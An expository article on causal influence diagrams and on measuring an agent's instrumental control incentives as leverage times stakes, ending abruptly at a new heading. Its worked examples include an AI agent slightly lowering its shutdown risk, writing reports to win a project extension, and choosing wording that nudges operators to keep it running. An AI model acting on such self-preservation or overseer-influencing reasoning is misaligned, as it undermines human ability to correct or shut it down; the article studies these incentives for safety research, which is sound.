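# Weak causal influence over high-stakes variables: how large an incentive it gives an agent

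## What a causal diagram says about an agent's incentives

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to do well by some objective. AI safety researchers study which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to influence in pursuing that objective, because these may include things its designers want left alone, such as its off switch, the people who oversee it, and the process that computes its reward. Often the agent can influence these only slightly. Suppose one of its actions lowers the chance that its operators will shut it down from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. If shutdown would barely affect how well the agent meets its objective, it probably has no reason to take that action. But if nearly everything it could achieve depends on staying switched on, that tenth of a percentage point may be worth more than anything else it could do with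 the same effort.

Whether an agent has an incentive is a separate question from how large the incentive is. There is a well-developed theory for determining whether an incentive exists, which uses a causal diagram and needs no numbers.

### Expected utility and causal influence diagrams

Utility is a number assigned to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes that serve the objective better. Expected utility is the average utility over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of an agent that decides whether to run a sprinkler, where healthy grass has utility 1 and unhealthy grass has utility 0. The grass is healthy nine times in ten with the sprinkler on, so the expected utility is 0.9, compared with 0.1 with it off. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent may observe, and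 it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. In the shutdown case, if continuing to run has utility 1 and shutdown has utility 0, the action raises expected utility from 0.950 to 0.951.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, its utility and the variables its decisions affect, with arrows for causal influence. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people decide well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of systems trained to optimise an objective. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into the decision node marks something the agent observes before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node.

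The shutdown agent's diagram has one arrow from its action to whether the operators shut it down, and another from that variable to its utility. A third arrow probably runs directly from the action to utility, since acting takes effort. The path from action through shutdown to utility is a channel, which is a causal path from the agent's decision through some variable to its utility.

The graph alone contains no probabilities or utilities. Adding them requires giving each node except the decision a function that determines its value from the nodes pointing into it and its own random term, then giving the random terms a probability distribution. The result is called a structural causal influence model (Everitt et al.). Its decision node has no function until the agent picks a policy. Many different models can share the same graph, including one in which the action changes the probability of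 shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point and one in which it completely determines whether shutdown happens.

### The instrumental control incentive

Decision analysis already had a concept close to the one needed here, the value of control, which is how much an agent would gain if it could set a variable freely, whether or not it can affect that variable. Carey illustrates it with a player who gets 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Without seeing the coin, the player can expect 0.5. A player who could place the coin would get 1 every time, so the value of control is 0.5. This is a poor guide to behaviour if the player cannot touch the coin. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism with the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation,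 even with no way to bring that about.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can change its expected utility through that variable. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

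In symbols, let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable, $\mathcal{U}$ the total utility and $o$ what the agent observes when it decides. Write $E_{\pi}$ for an average taken while the agent follows policy $\pi$. The variable $X$ carries an instrumental control incentive if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$E_{\pi}(\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o) \neq E_{\pi}(\mathcal{U} \mid o).$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility when it follows its optimal policy. For the left-hand side, we first find $X_d$, the value $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. We then force $X$ to that value, leave the actual decision and all its other effects as they were, and calculate the utility. The 2021 definition leaves the source of $d$ unspecified, but Carey and colleagues had stated a year earlier that for each optimal policy there must be some situation with a positive probability, and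 some alternative decision $d$, for which the two sides differ. Statisticians call this kind of difference a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable.

Suppose first that the shutdown agent can act without penalty. The optimal policy is to act, and the right-hand side is 0.951. The left-hand side uses the shutdown risk that would have followed from not acting, and it is 0.950. The two sides differ, which is all the definition requires for the incentive to exist.

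Suppose instead that acting reduces utility by 0.01. Expected utility is then 0.941 if the agent acts and 0.950 if it doesn't, so the optimal agent leaves its shutdown risk unchanged. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because its expected utility would rise from 0.950 to 0.951 if it could have the lower risk without acting. An instrumental control incentive therefore implies only that the agent could gain or lose utility through the channel, not that an optimal agent will use it.

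That is one reason to distinguish the concept from intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and the instrumental control incentive to whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable through the decision. The definition of the incentive also excludes side effects. A variable that has no influence on utility carries no instrumental control incentive, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way.

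### The path criterion

Checking the definition directly takes a full model, with all its functions and probabilities. Everitt and colleagues proved that a much simpler test works on the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

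A dashed arrow stands for a chain of any number of arrows, all pointing forwards. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph has it.

The criterion is sound because, whenever it rules an incentive out, the incentive is absent from every model that fits the graph. It is also complete because, if the path is there, some model that fits the graph has the incentive, so the graph alone cannot rule it out.

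If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ would have had the same value under $d$, so setting $X$ to $X_d$ changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to any utility node, then changing $X$ does not change utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so the criterion is sound. The argument uses only the structure of the graph, so it holds for any probabilities and utilities.

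To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with the incentive for any graph that has the required path. Each variable is 0 or 1. Every node on the path copies the value of the node before it, and every variable off the path is fixed at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead forced to the value it would have had under the decision 0, the nodes after it copy that 0 and utility falls to 0. The two sides of the definition therefore differ, so the model has the incentive.

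This model is extreme because the agent sets the variable with certainty and its entire utility depends on the result. One such case is enough for the theorem, but the same graph is also compatible with functions under which $X$ does not depend on the decision, and then there is no incentive. The agent whose influence is a tenth of a percentage point lies between these two cases, much closer to the second.

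So a missing path is far more informative than a present one. *MONA* (2025) relies on this. It describes a way of training agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding their actions) in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. By the path criterion, such an agent has a control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

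### A recommender that can shift opinions

The running example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests without polarising the user into clicking more predictably. In the diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks.

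The diagram has a directed path from the choice of posts through the user's later opinions to clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on, and a recommender could then raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also influence clicks, so they admit a positive value of control, but the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on them because no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts.

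These results describe only which incentives the diagram allows. They are the same for a recommender that shifts opinions so slightly that clicks barely change and for one that gains many clicks by radicalising its users, because both have the same diagram.

The designers can rule out an incentive to change the user's opinions by instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. The posts may still change those opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to utility, so no model that fits the diagram gives the system an incentive to change them. In practice, this holds only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences and not the effects of earlier posts. Even then, Carey points out, the user may already have preferred to click on the persuasive videos, in which case the system shifts opinions as a side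 effect. Carey and colleagues also warn that an incentive to control one variable can, by proxy, produce the same decisions as an incentive to control another, even when the diagram rules out the second incentive.

### Where the diagram stops

The criterion is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If a variable affects utility but the modeller leaves out the arrow, the criterion will wrongly rule out an incentive on that variable, and data on how outcomes vary with the agent's policy may not expose the mistake. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that have identical probabilities under every policy, but only the one with the arrow gets the incentive right.

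A subtler difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent pursuing reward over two time steps, the future state of its environment lies on a path to utility and meets the criterion. But the future state becomes a side effect, and the incentive disappears from the diagram, if we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent. The system itself is the same in both cases, and any harmful influence it has on the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

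Even a correct diagram does not show how strong the shutdown agent's incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their discussion. Because their results depend only on causal structure, they hold even when the quantities involved are unknown, but they cannot be used to compare "the relative strength of different incentives". In a later forum post, Everitt and colleagues describe graphical analysis as limited to a "binary distinction". The remark concerns response incentives, which involve whether an agent's decision reacts to changes in its environment, but it applies equally to a control criterion that checks only for a path. In the same post, they leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

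The size of the incentive can be calculated once a model includes numbers. The two sides of the definition differ by 1 in the copying model and by 0.001 for the shutdown agent. The shutdown agent's figure is leverage (how far the action shifts the probability of shutdown) times stakes (how much expected utility depends on shutdown). One can then compare it with the utility the agent would lose by acting.

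## Measuring an incentive as leverage times stakes

An instrumental control incentive exists when two expected utilities differ, and the size of the difference is a natural measure of the incentive. Everitt and colleagues point out that this difference corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect. Pearl's formula for such effects reduces to leverage times stakes when the variable has two possible values, under conditions that often hold at least roughly.

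### The natural indirect effect and its baseline

To isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through one variable, we have to switch off everything else the action does, and we can't do that by holding variables constant. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) solves this with a thought experiment about a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect their disease. To find how much of the drug's effect comes through aspirin, we imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they were on the drug. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

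For an agent, let $a_0$ be a baseline action, $a_1$ the action it is considering, $X$ the variable and $U$ its utility. The natural indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = E(U_{a_0,\,X_{a_1}}) - E(U_{a_0}).$$

The agent takes the baseline action in both terms. In the first, $X$ has the value it would have had under $a_1$, and in the second, $X$ has the value that results from the baseline action.

The measured effect depends on which action we choose as the baseline. Here we use the action the agent would take if it disregarded the channel. The shutdown agent would get on with its task and leave its shutdown risk at 5 per cent. Everitt and colleagues instead start from the agent's optimal policy and compare it with some alternative. The shutdown agent's optimal policy is to act, if acting doesn't lower its utility in some other way, so their comparison gives $0.950 - 0.951 = -0.001$, the utility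 the agent would lose through the channel by not acting. Measured from inaction, the effect is $+0.001$. The two effects are the same size because staying on is worth the same to this agent whether or not it acts.

### From the mediation formula to a product

The first term of the natural indirect effect combines what happens under two different actions, and no experiment can put the same case through both. We can avoid the difficulty if there is no confounding, which here means that no hidden common cause links the action, the variable and utility. To see why, average over the values $x$ that $X$ could take under $a_1$:

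$$E(U_{a_0,\,X_{a_1}}) = \sum_x E(U_{a_0,\,x} \mid X_{a_1} = x)\, P(X_{a_1} = x).$$

Without confounding, knowing the value $X$ would have had under $a_1$ gives no information about how much utility the agent would get under $a_0$ with $X$ forced to $x$. The condition inside the expectation therefore makes no difference, and we can drop it. What remains is the expected utility for each value of $X$ under the baseline action, weighted by the probability of that value under $a_1$. Treating the second term the same way and subtracting gives

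$$\text{NIE} = \sum_x E(U \mid a_0, x)\,\big[P(x \mid a_1) - P(x \mid a_0)\big].$$

This is the mediation formula, which Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, presents as applying to any type of variable and any distribution. Every quantity on the right is an ordinary probability or average one could estimate from data.

Now suppose $X$ has only two values, 1 if the operators keep the agent running and 0 if they shut it down. Any probability the action adds to one value has to come from the other, so the two terms of the sum combine:

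$$\text{NIE} = \underbrace{\big[P(1 \mid a_1) - P(1 \mid a_0)\big]}_{\text{leverage}} \times \underbrace{\big[E(U \mid a_0, 1) - E(U \mid a_0, 0)\big]}_{\text{stakes}}.$$

This is exact for leverage of any size, and the shutdown agent's figures give $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$, as before.

Coefficients from a fitted statistical model are not a substitute for leverage or stakes. In an example from Pearl, an action raises an intermediate variable by 0.5, and that variable has a coefficient of 0.5 in a logistic model of the outcome, in which the predicted probability levels off near 0 and 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but if the outcome starts at even odds, Pearl's formula gives an indirect effect of only about 0.06.

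### Two channels compared

Suppose an agent has time for only one of two tasks. It can write a progress report for a committee that is deciding whether to extend the agent's project. The report would raise the probability of an extension, which is worth 10,000 units of utility, from 0.010 to 0.011. Or it can prepare a request for extra storage, which is worth 5 units. The request would raise the probability of getting the storage from 0.1 to 0.9.

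The progress report has leverage of 0.001 and stakes of 10,000, so the agent gains 10. The storage request has leverage of 0.8 and stakes of 5, so the agent gains 4. If the two tasks take the same effort and have no other effects, the agent should write the progress report, even though doing so produces on average only one extra extension per thousand attempts. The agent has 800 times less leverage over the committee than over the storage, but the stakes are 2,000 times larger.

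### Why causal strength in bits is a poor guide

Another measure of influence, from information theory, is the mutual information between an action and a variable, which is the average number of bits that learning one provides about the other. Suppose the agent is equally likely to prepare the storage request or not. Approval then has a probability of one half overall, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know what the agent did, the probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. For the committee's decision, knowing what the agent did reduces an uncertainty of 0.084 bits by only about 0.00002 bits. By this measure, the progress report has some 30,000 times less influence than the storage request, even though it gives the agent the larger incentive.

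The number of bits does indicate how easily an observer could detect the influence. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), distinguishing a probability of 0.010 from one of 0.011 takes roughly 160,000 trials of each action. A handful of trials would be enough to detect the effect of the storage request. An agent can therefore have a large incentive even when its influence is nearly impossible to observe.

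*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives the most careful proposal for measuring causal strength in bits. The method cuts an arrow in a causal diagram and replaces the values it carried with random ones, drawn independently but with the same overall frequencies. The arrow's strength is the relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the original distribution and the one after the cut. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the arrow from a patient's choice about vaccination to infection amounts to handing out the same number of vaccines at random. If the only arrow into a variable comes from the agent's decision, the arrow's strength equals the mutual information between the decision and the variable.

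This measure cannot depend on the stakes. One of its postulates says that an arrow's strength may depend only on how its target responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed, so the target's effects on other variables, including utility, are irrelevant. If we exchanged the stakes of the two channels, making the storage worth 10,000 and the extension worth 5, neither arrow's strength would change.

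Measuring the next arrow, from the variable to utility, does not help either. Mutual information stays the same if we multiply every utility by a thousand. That arrow also carries much randomness that the agent did not influence. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) distinguishes information that a variable inherits from its causes from information that arises at the variable itself, which arrow strength and mediation analysis do not. Nearly all the uncertainty in the committee's decision arises at the decision itself.

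Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If an agent always writes the progress report, its choice no longer varies and the mutual information is zero, even though its reason for writing is as strong as before. Channel capacity avoids this problem by using the mix of actions that maximizes mutual information. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as a measure of potential influence, and prefer mutual information partly because capacity is hard to estimate when some actions are rare. For our two channels, however, capacity is almost the same as the mutual information with equally likely actions, so the ranking doesn't change.

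Janzing and colleagues instead wanted an objective way to tell weak arrows from strong ones, so that a modeller can decide how much detail a diagram needs. They wanted to treat all values alike, whereas mediation analysis studies a switch from one particular value to another. An agent choosing between two actions is considering such a switch. If a modeller trimmed an agent's diagram by removing arrows that carry few bits, the arrow to the committee's decision would be among the first to go, and the path criterion would then wrongly rule out the larger of the two incentives.

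### Variables with many values

Many variables that matter to an agent can take more than two values, such as how much computing power it receives or how large a reward it gets. The mediation formula still applies to these variables, but it does not always reduce to one leverage multiplied by one difference in utility.

An incentive equals leverage times stakes if each extra unit of the variable adds the same amount of utility. Pearl shows that the effect on expected utility is then the change in the variable's average times the utility per unit, however the rest of the distribution changes. For example, an agent that gains 3 units of utility per hour of computing time, and can raise its expected allocation by 0.2 hours, has an incentive of 0.6 units of utility.

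Without that assumption we can still set a limit. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each value:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P(x \mid a_1) - P(x \mid a_0)\big|.$$

This is the total amount of probability that the action moves from some values to others. Moving probability from one value to another changes expected utility by at most the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst values. Writing $R$ for that gap, we get

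$$|\text{NIE}| \le R \times \text{TV}.$$

When the variable has two values, the total variation distance is the size of the leverage, and the bound is exact. When it has more, the bound is exact if the action moves probability only between the worst values and the best.

For example, suppose the operators may shut an agent down, restrict it or give it full access, with utilities of 0, 6,000 and 10,000. The probabilities are 0.100, 0.300 and 0.600 at baseline, and 0.099, 0.299 and 0.602 if the agent acts. The total variation distance is 0.002, so the gain can be at most 20. The mediation formula gives a gain of 14, because half of the shifted probability comes from restricted access, which was already worth 6,000.

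### How little information a given leverage needs

Total variation also connects leverage to bits, through a result known as Pinsker's inequality. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, with relative entropy $D$ measured in natural logarithms,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) \ge 2\,\text{TV}^2.$$

The two-valued case takes a few lines. Let the probabilities of the value 1 be $p$ and $q$, and consider the left side minus the right:

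$$f(q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} - 2(p-q)^2.$$

This is zero when $q = p$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$f'(q) = (q-p)\left[\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right].$$

Since $q(1-q)$ is at most $1/4$, the bracket is never negative. So $f$ does not decrease as $q$ moves away from $p$ in either direction, and it is never negative. For variables with more than two values, we merge the values that are more likely under $P$ into one value and the rest into another. Merging cannot increase the relative entropy. The difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give the first group is the total variation distance, so the two-valued result holds for these variables too.

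To apply this to an agent, suppose again that it is equally likely to take either action, and let $L$ be the size of its leverage. Each action's distribution is $L/2$ away from the average of the two. The mutual information is the mean relative entropy of the two distributions from that average, so it is at least $2(L/2)^2 = L^2/2$ nats, or about $0.72\,L^2$ bits.

The minimum grows with the square of the leverage, so it is tiny when the leverage is small. Leverage of 0.001 needs about 0.0000007 bits. An action that raises a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 uses almost exactly that much. The progress report has the same leverage but uses about 24 times as much, because a shift of a given size is easier to detect when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

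The inequality also limits leverage to at most about 1.18 times the square root of the number of bits a channel carries. A channel carrying a millionth of a bit could therefore have leverage of up to 0.0012, which at stakes of 10,000 is an incentive of nearly 12. That is about three times what the agent gains from the storage request, which carries half a bit. Making this limit ten times smaller requires cutting the information by a factor of a hundred. Restricting a channel's information therefore lowers the limit on the incentive only slowly, and the limit is useful only if the stakes are bounded too.

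### When the action changes what the variable is worth

The product of leverage and stakes can mislead if the action also changes the stakes. Pearl gives an example with made-up data on a drug that stimulates an enzyme. The drug raises the share of patients with the enzyme from 40 to 75 per cent, so its leverage is 0.35. The enzyme raises the recovery rate from 20 to 30 per cent without the drug and from 40 to 80 per cent with it. The enzyme's stakes are therefore 0.10 without the drug and 0.40 with it, and the indirect effect is 0.035 or 0.14 depending on which stakes we use.

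Pearl's definition holds the action at the baseline, which gives 0.035. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) holds it at the new action, which gives 0.14, and notes that the alternative is equally possible mathematically. For an agent deciding what to do, the textbook's choice has a practical advantage, because its parts add up to the whole difference between the two actions:

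$$\begin{aligned} E(U \mid a_1) - E(U \mid a_0) ={}& \sum_x \big[E(U \mid a_1, x) - E(U \mid a_0, x)\big] P(x \mid a_0) \\ &+ \sum_x E(U \mid a_1, x)\big[P(x \mid a_1) - P(x \mid a_0)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first sum is the effect of the action with the variable's probabilities held at baseline. In the drug example it is 0.32, and adding 0.14 gives the total effect of 0.46. Adding Pearl's 0.035 instead gives only 0.355. The missing 0.105 is the leverage, 0.35, times the change in stakes, 0.30.

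The statistician Tyler VanderWeele splits the total effect into four components, one of which, the mediated interaction, is this missing amount. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out this four-way decomposition in general form. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives a version for two-valued variables, in which the mediated interaction is explicitly a change in stakes multiplied by a change in probability.

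An AI agent could easily be in this position. Suppose an action slightly lowers its risk of shutdown and also obtains computing power that is useful only while it runs. The action then raises the stakes of staying on, so stakes measured at the baseline understate the incentive. If the agent would certainly be shut down at the baseline, and would have nothing useful to do even if it stayed on, the baseline stakes are zero, and so are Pearl's direct and indirect effects. The action could still be valuable, because it gives the agent both a chance of staying on and something useful to do if it does. Measuring the stakes under the action being considered avoids the error, as long as any cost is measured at the baseline probabilities.

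### When leverage differs between contexts

Multiplying average leverage by average stakes can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the committee is equally likely to be considering a token extension worth nothing or a full extension worth 20,000, and the agent does not know which. Its progress report raises the probability of a token extension by 0.002 and has no effect on the decision about a full one. Average leverage is 0.001 and average stakes are 10,000, as before, so their product is 10. But the agent gains nothing, because its report affects only the decision about the worthless extension. If the report instead affected only the decision about a full extension, the gain would be 20.

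When contexts differ, the mediation formula has to be applied within each context $w$ before averaging, as in the more general version that Pearl derived. For a two-valued variable this gives

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_w P(w)\,L(w)\,S(w) = \bar{L}\,\bar{S} + \text{Cov}(L, S),$$

where $L(w)$ and $S(w)$ are the leverage and stakes in context $w$, $\bar{L}$ and $\bar{S}$ are their averages, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. The product of averages is correct only when the covariance is zero, for instance because either leverage or stakes are the same in every context.

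Multiplying average leverage by average stakes can even give the wrong sign. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, one with leverage of 0.03 and stakes of −100, the other with leverage of −0.01 and stakes of 300. The averages are 0.01 and 100, which suggests a gain of 1, but the agent loses 3 in each context. Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, similarly warns political scientists that multiplying average effects can reverse the sign of an indirect effect or hide it completely, even when each average is estimated without bias. One remedy Glynn recommends is stratification, or analysing the contexts separately.

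Leverage should be calculated given what the agent knows when it decides, as the definition of an instrumental control incentive already requires. Janzing and colleagues give a counterexample to measuring causal strength by the average causal effect, which for a two-valued variable is the same as leverage. In it, an outcome is 1 exactly when one variable differs from a fair coin toss. If that variable is the agent's choice, the outcome is 1 half the time whatever the agent chooses, so the agent's average leverage is zero even though its choice always affects the outcome. Zero is the correct measure of incentive if the agent cannot see the coin and cares only about the outcome. If the agent can see the coin, it controls the outcome completely and its leverage is 1.

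A context that affects both the variable and utility also makes stakes harder to estimate. If operators tend to shut down failing projects, agents that were shut down will have achieved less than agents that kept running, partly because their projects were already failing. Comparing the two groups would therefore overstate the stakes. The relevant comparison is between shutting down and continuing the same project in the same circumstances.

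### Value of control as an upper limit

Value of control is the gain from being able to set a variable freely. It depends on the stakes and on how likely the good outcome already is, but not on how much leverage the agent has. Suppose the chess program that Carey and colleagues discuss wins half its games, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Being able to make its opponent resign immediately would be worth 0.5. If no move affects the chance of an immediate resignation, the program has no leverage over it and so no incentive to cause it. If a startling opening move raised that chance by one in ten thousand, the incentive would be about 0.00005, while the value of control would hardly change.

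Definitions of intention can have a similar flaw. *The Reasons that Agents Act* corrects an earlier definition under which an agent could intend an outcome it did not believe it could influence.

Value of control greatly exaggerates the difference between the two channels' incentives. After writing the progress report, the agent still has a 98.9 per cent chance of not getting the extension, so being able to set the committee's decision would be worth another 9,890. After preparing the storage request, being able to set the approval would be worth only another 0.5. The ratio of these two values is nearly 20,000 to 1, whereas the ratio of the actual incentives is 2.5 to 1.

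The value of control can even be zero where the incentive is greatest. In the copying model that Everitt and colleagues use in their completeness proof, the agent already sets the variable with certainty, so being able to set it directly would add nothing, although the agent's utility depends entirely on that variable.

However, full control sets a useful ceiling on what the agent can gain relative to the baseline action, because no action can do more through a two-valued variable than make the better value certain. For the committee's decision, that certainty would be worth $0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}900$, of which the progress report secures 10. For the storage request, it would be worth 4.5, of which the agent secures 4. The agent therefore has little left to gain from the storage decision, but raising its leverage over the committee from 0.001 to 0.002 would add another 10, more than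 twice the most it could gain from the storage.

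## Costs and the threshold for using a weak channel

The agent can gain 10 units of utility by writing the progress report and influencing the committee, but it then has to give up the storage request, which would have gained it 4. Its net incentive to write the report is therefore 6. If it had to give up something worth 11 instead, it would not write the report, although its leverage over the committee and the stakes would be the same.

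### The break-even point

In the drug example, the difference between two actions was the action's direct effect plus leverage times stakes, with the stakes $S$ measured under the new action. When the direct effect is a loss, its size is the cost:

$$C = -\sum_x \big[E(U \mid a_1, x) - E(U \mid a_0, x)\big] P(x \mid a_0).$$

The whole difference between the actions is then $LS - C$, the net incentive. If the stakes are positive, the agent gains by using the channel exactly when

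$$L > \frac{C}{S}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold leverage. For the progress report it is $4/10{,}000 = 0.0004$, and the agent's leverage of 0.001 is two and a half times that. The shutdown agent that would have lost 0.01 by acting had a threshold of 0.01, ten times its leverage, so it did not try to change its shutdown risk.

The threshold falls as the stakes rise. Justifying a cost of 4 takes leverage of 0.0004 when the stakes are 10,000, but only 0.000004 when they are a million, so any nonzero leverage can matter unless something limits the stakes. If the stakes are zero, no leverage is enough, and any cost deters the agent from using the channel. Some proposed shutdown designs rely on this.

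If using a channel has zero cost, the threshold is zero, and an agent that maximizes expected utility exactly will use any channel with positive leverage, even one in a trillion. The cost is zero whenever two ways of doing the task are equally good. For example, an agent drafting a summary for its operators might find two wordings that inform them equally well, one of which makes them very slightly more likely to keep the agent running. An exact maximizer would choose that wording. Real systems estimate their options imperfectly, and a difference of one in a trillion would probably be smaller than the estimation error.

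### The calculus of voting

Voting is the best-known case of slight influence over something important. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, wrote the reward from voting as

$$R = PB - C + D,$$

where $P$ is the chance that one vote decides the election, $B$ is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, $C$ is the cost of voting and $D$ is the satisfaction of doing a citizen's duty. Without $D$ this is the net incentive, with $P$ as leverage and $B$ as stakes, and a citizen should vote only if $P$ exceeds $C/B$.

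A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated $P$ from state polls. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for a win in the electoral college by the chance that the state's vote would then be tied. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

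Suppose voting takes time worth \$10. For the average voter, the personal stakes would have to exceed \$600 million to justify voting, and no ordinary voter gains that much from an election. But in a country of 300 million people, \$600 million is \$2 each. A voter who values everyone's benefit equally, and who expects the better candidate to be worth more than \$2 to the average person, has a reason to vote. In the closest states, the threshold is about 33 cents. For the same \$10, the chance of casting the deciding vote varies widely by state. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put it at 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, 1 in 5 million in Maine, and almost zero in Maryland and Oklahoma.

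A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result, but it also raises the stakes because the result affects more people. A short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, which appears in the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), shows that in a single-level election with N voters, the chance of a decisive vote cannot be much below 1/N unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The proof assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak.

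A version of the bound can be proved in a few lines. Let $n$ be the number of other voters, assumed even, and let $u$ be the probability that the underdog wins. Each candidate wins in about $n/2$ of the possible vote counts. Because the distribution has a single peak, there is at least one side of the tie on which no count is more likely than the tie itself. Whichever side that is, its total probability is at least $u$, so the tie has a probability of at least about $2u/n$. If a coin toss would settle a tie, one extra vote turns an even chance into a certain win, which gives leverage of at least about $u/n$. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 20 per cent chance, the leverage is at least about 1 in 5 million.

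As Ord points out, the total value of the result grows with $n$ while the chance that one vote decides it shrinks as $1/n$, so the two roughly cancel. Voting is therefore worthwhile roughly when the preferred candidate's value to the average citizen exceeds the cost to the voter. An agent that is one of many influences on a decision could be in the same position if its objective counts benefits to everyone the decision affects.

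The duty term is more troublesome. It works as a negative cost, so it lowers the threshold to $(C-D)/B$, or removes it if $D$ exceeds $C$. Riker and Ordeshook later recalled that they had wanted to show that people respond rationally to how competitive an election is, but that adding $D$ raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. The same risk arises with AI agents, because whenever an agent leaves a channel alone, we can suppose a hidden cost large enough to explain it. The threshold predicts behaviour only if we can estimate the cost separately from the behaviour.

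### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic rule, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment helps on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

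$$p > \frac{1}{1 + B/H}.$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10 per cent.

The probability in this rule is the chance that the treatment has something to act on, which is different from leverage. A closer match comes from the case that Djulbegovic and colleagues add, in which the diagnosis is certain and treatment is meant to prevent a future event, such as another blood clot. If the risk without treatment is $M$ and treatment removes a fraction $r$ of it, the leverage is $Mr$. Measured in units where the event itself has a loss of 1, treatment is worthwhile if $Mr$ exceeds its harm $H$, so the risk has to be above

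$$M_t = \frac{H}{r}.$$

Suppose a drug prevents 80 per cent of clots, and its bleeding risk is as bad as a 2 per cent chance of a clot. The threshold for treatment is then a 2.5 per cent risk of a clot. For a patient who minds bleeding twice as much, it is 5 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such preferences by multiplying the treatment's harm by its value relative to the event being prevented, which has the same effect as dividing cost by stakes.

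This version is meant to prevent double counting. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, the classic formula can count the risk of that event twice, in both the probability and the utilities. Multiplying the shutdown agent's stakes by its 5 per cent risk of shutdown would be the same mistake, because the stakes are the full difference between running and being off, however unlikely shutdown is.

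### Paying for effort

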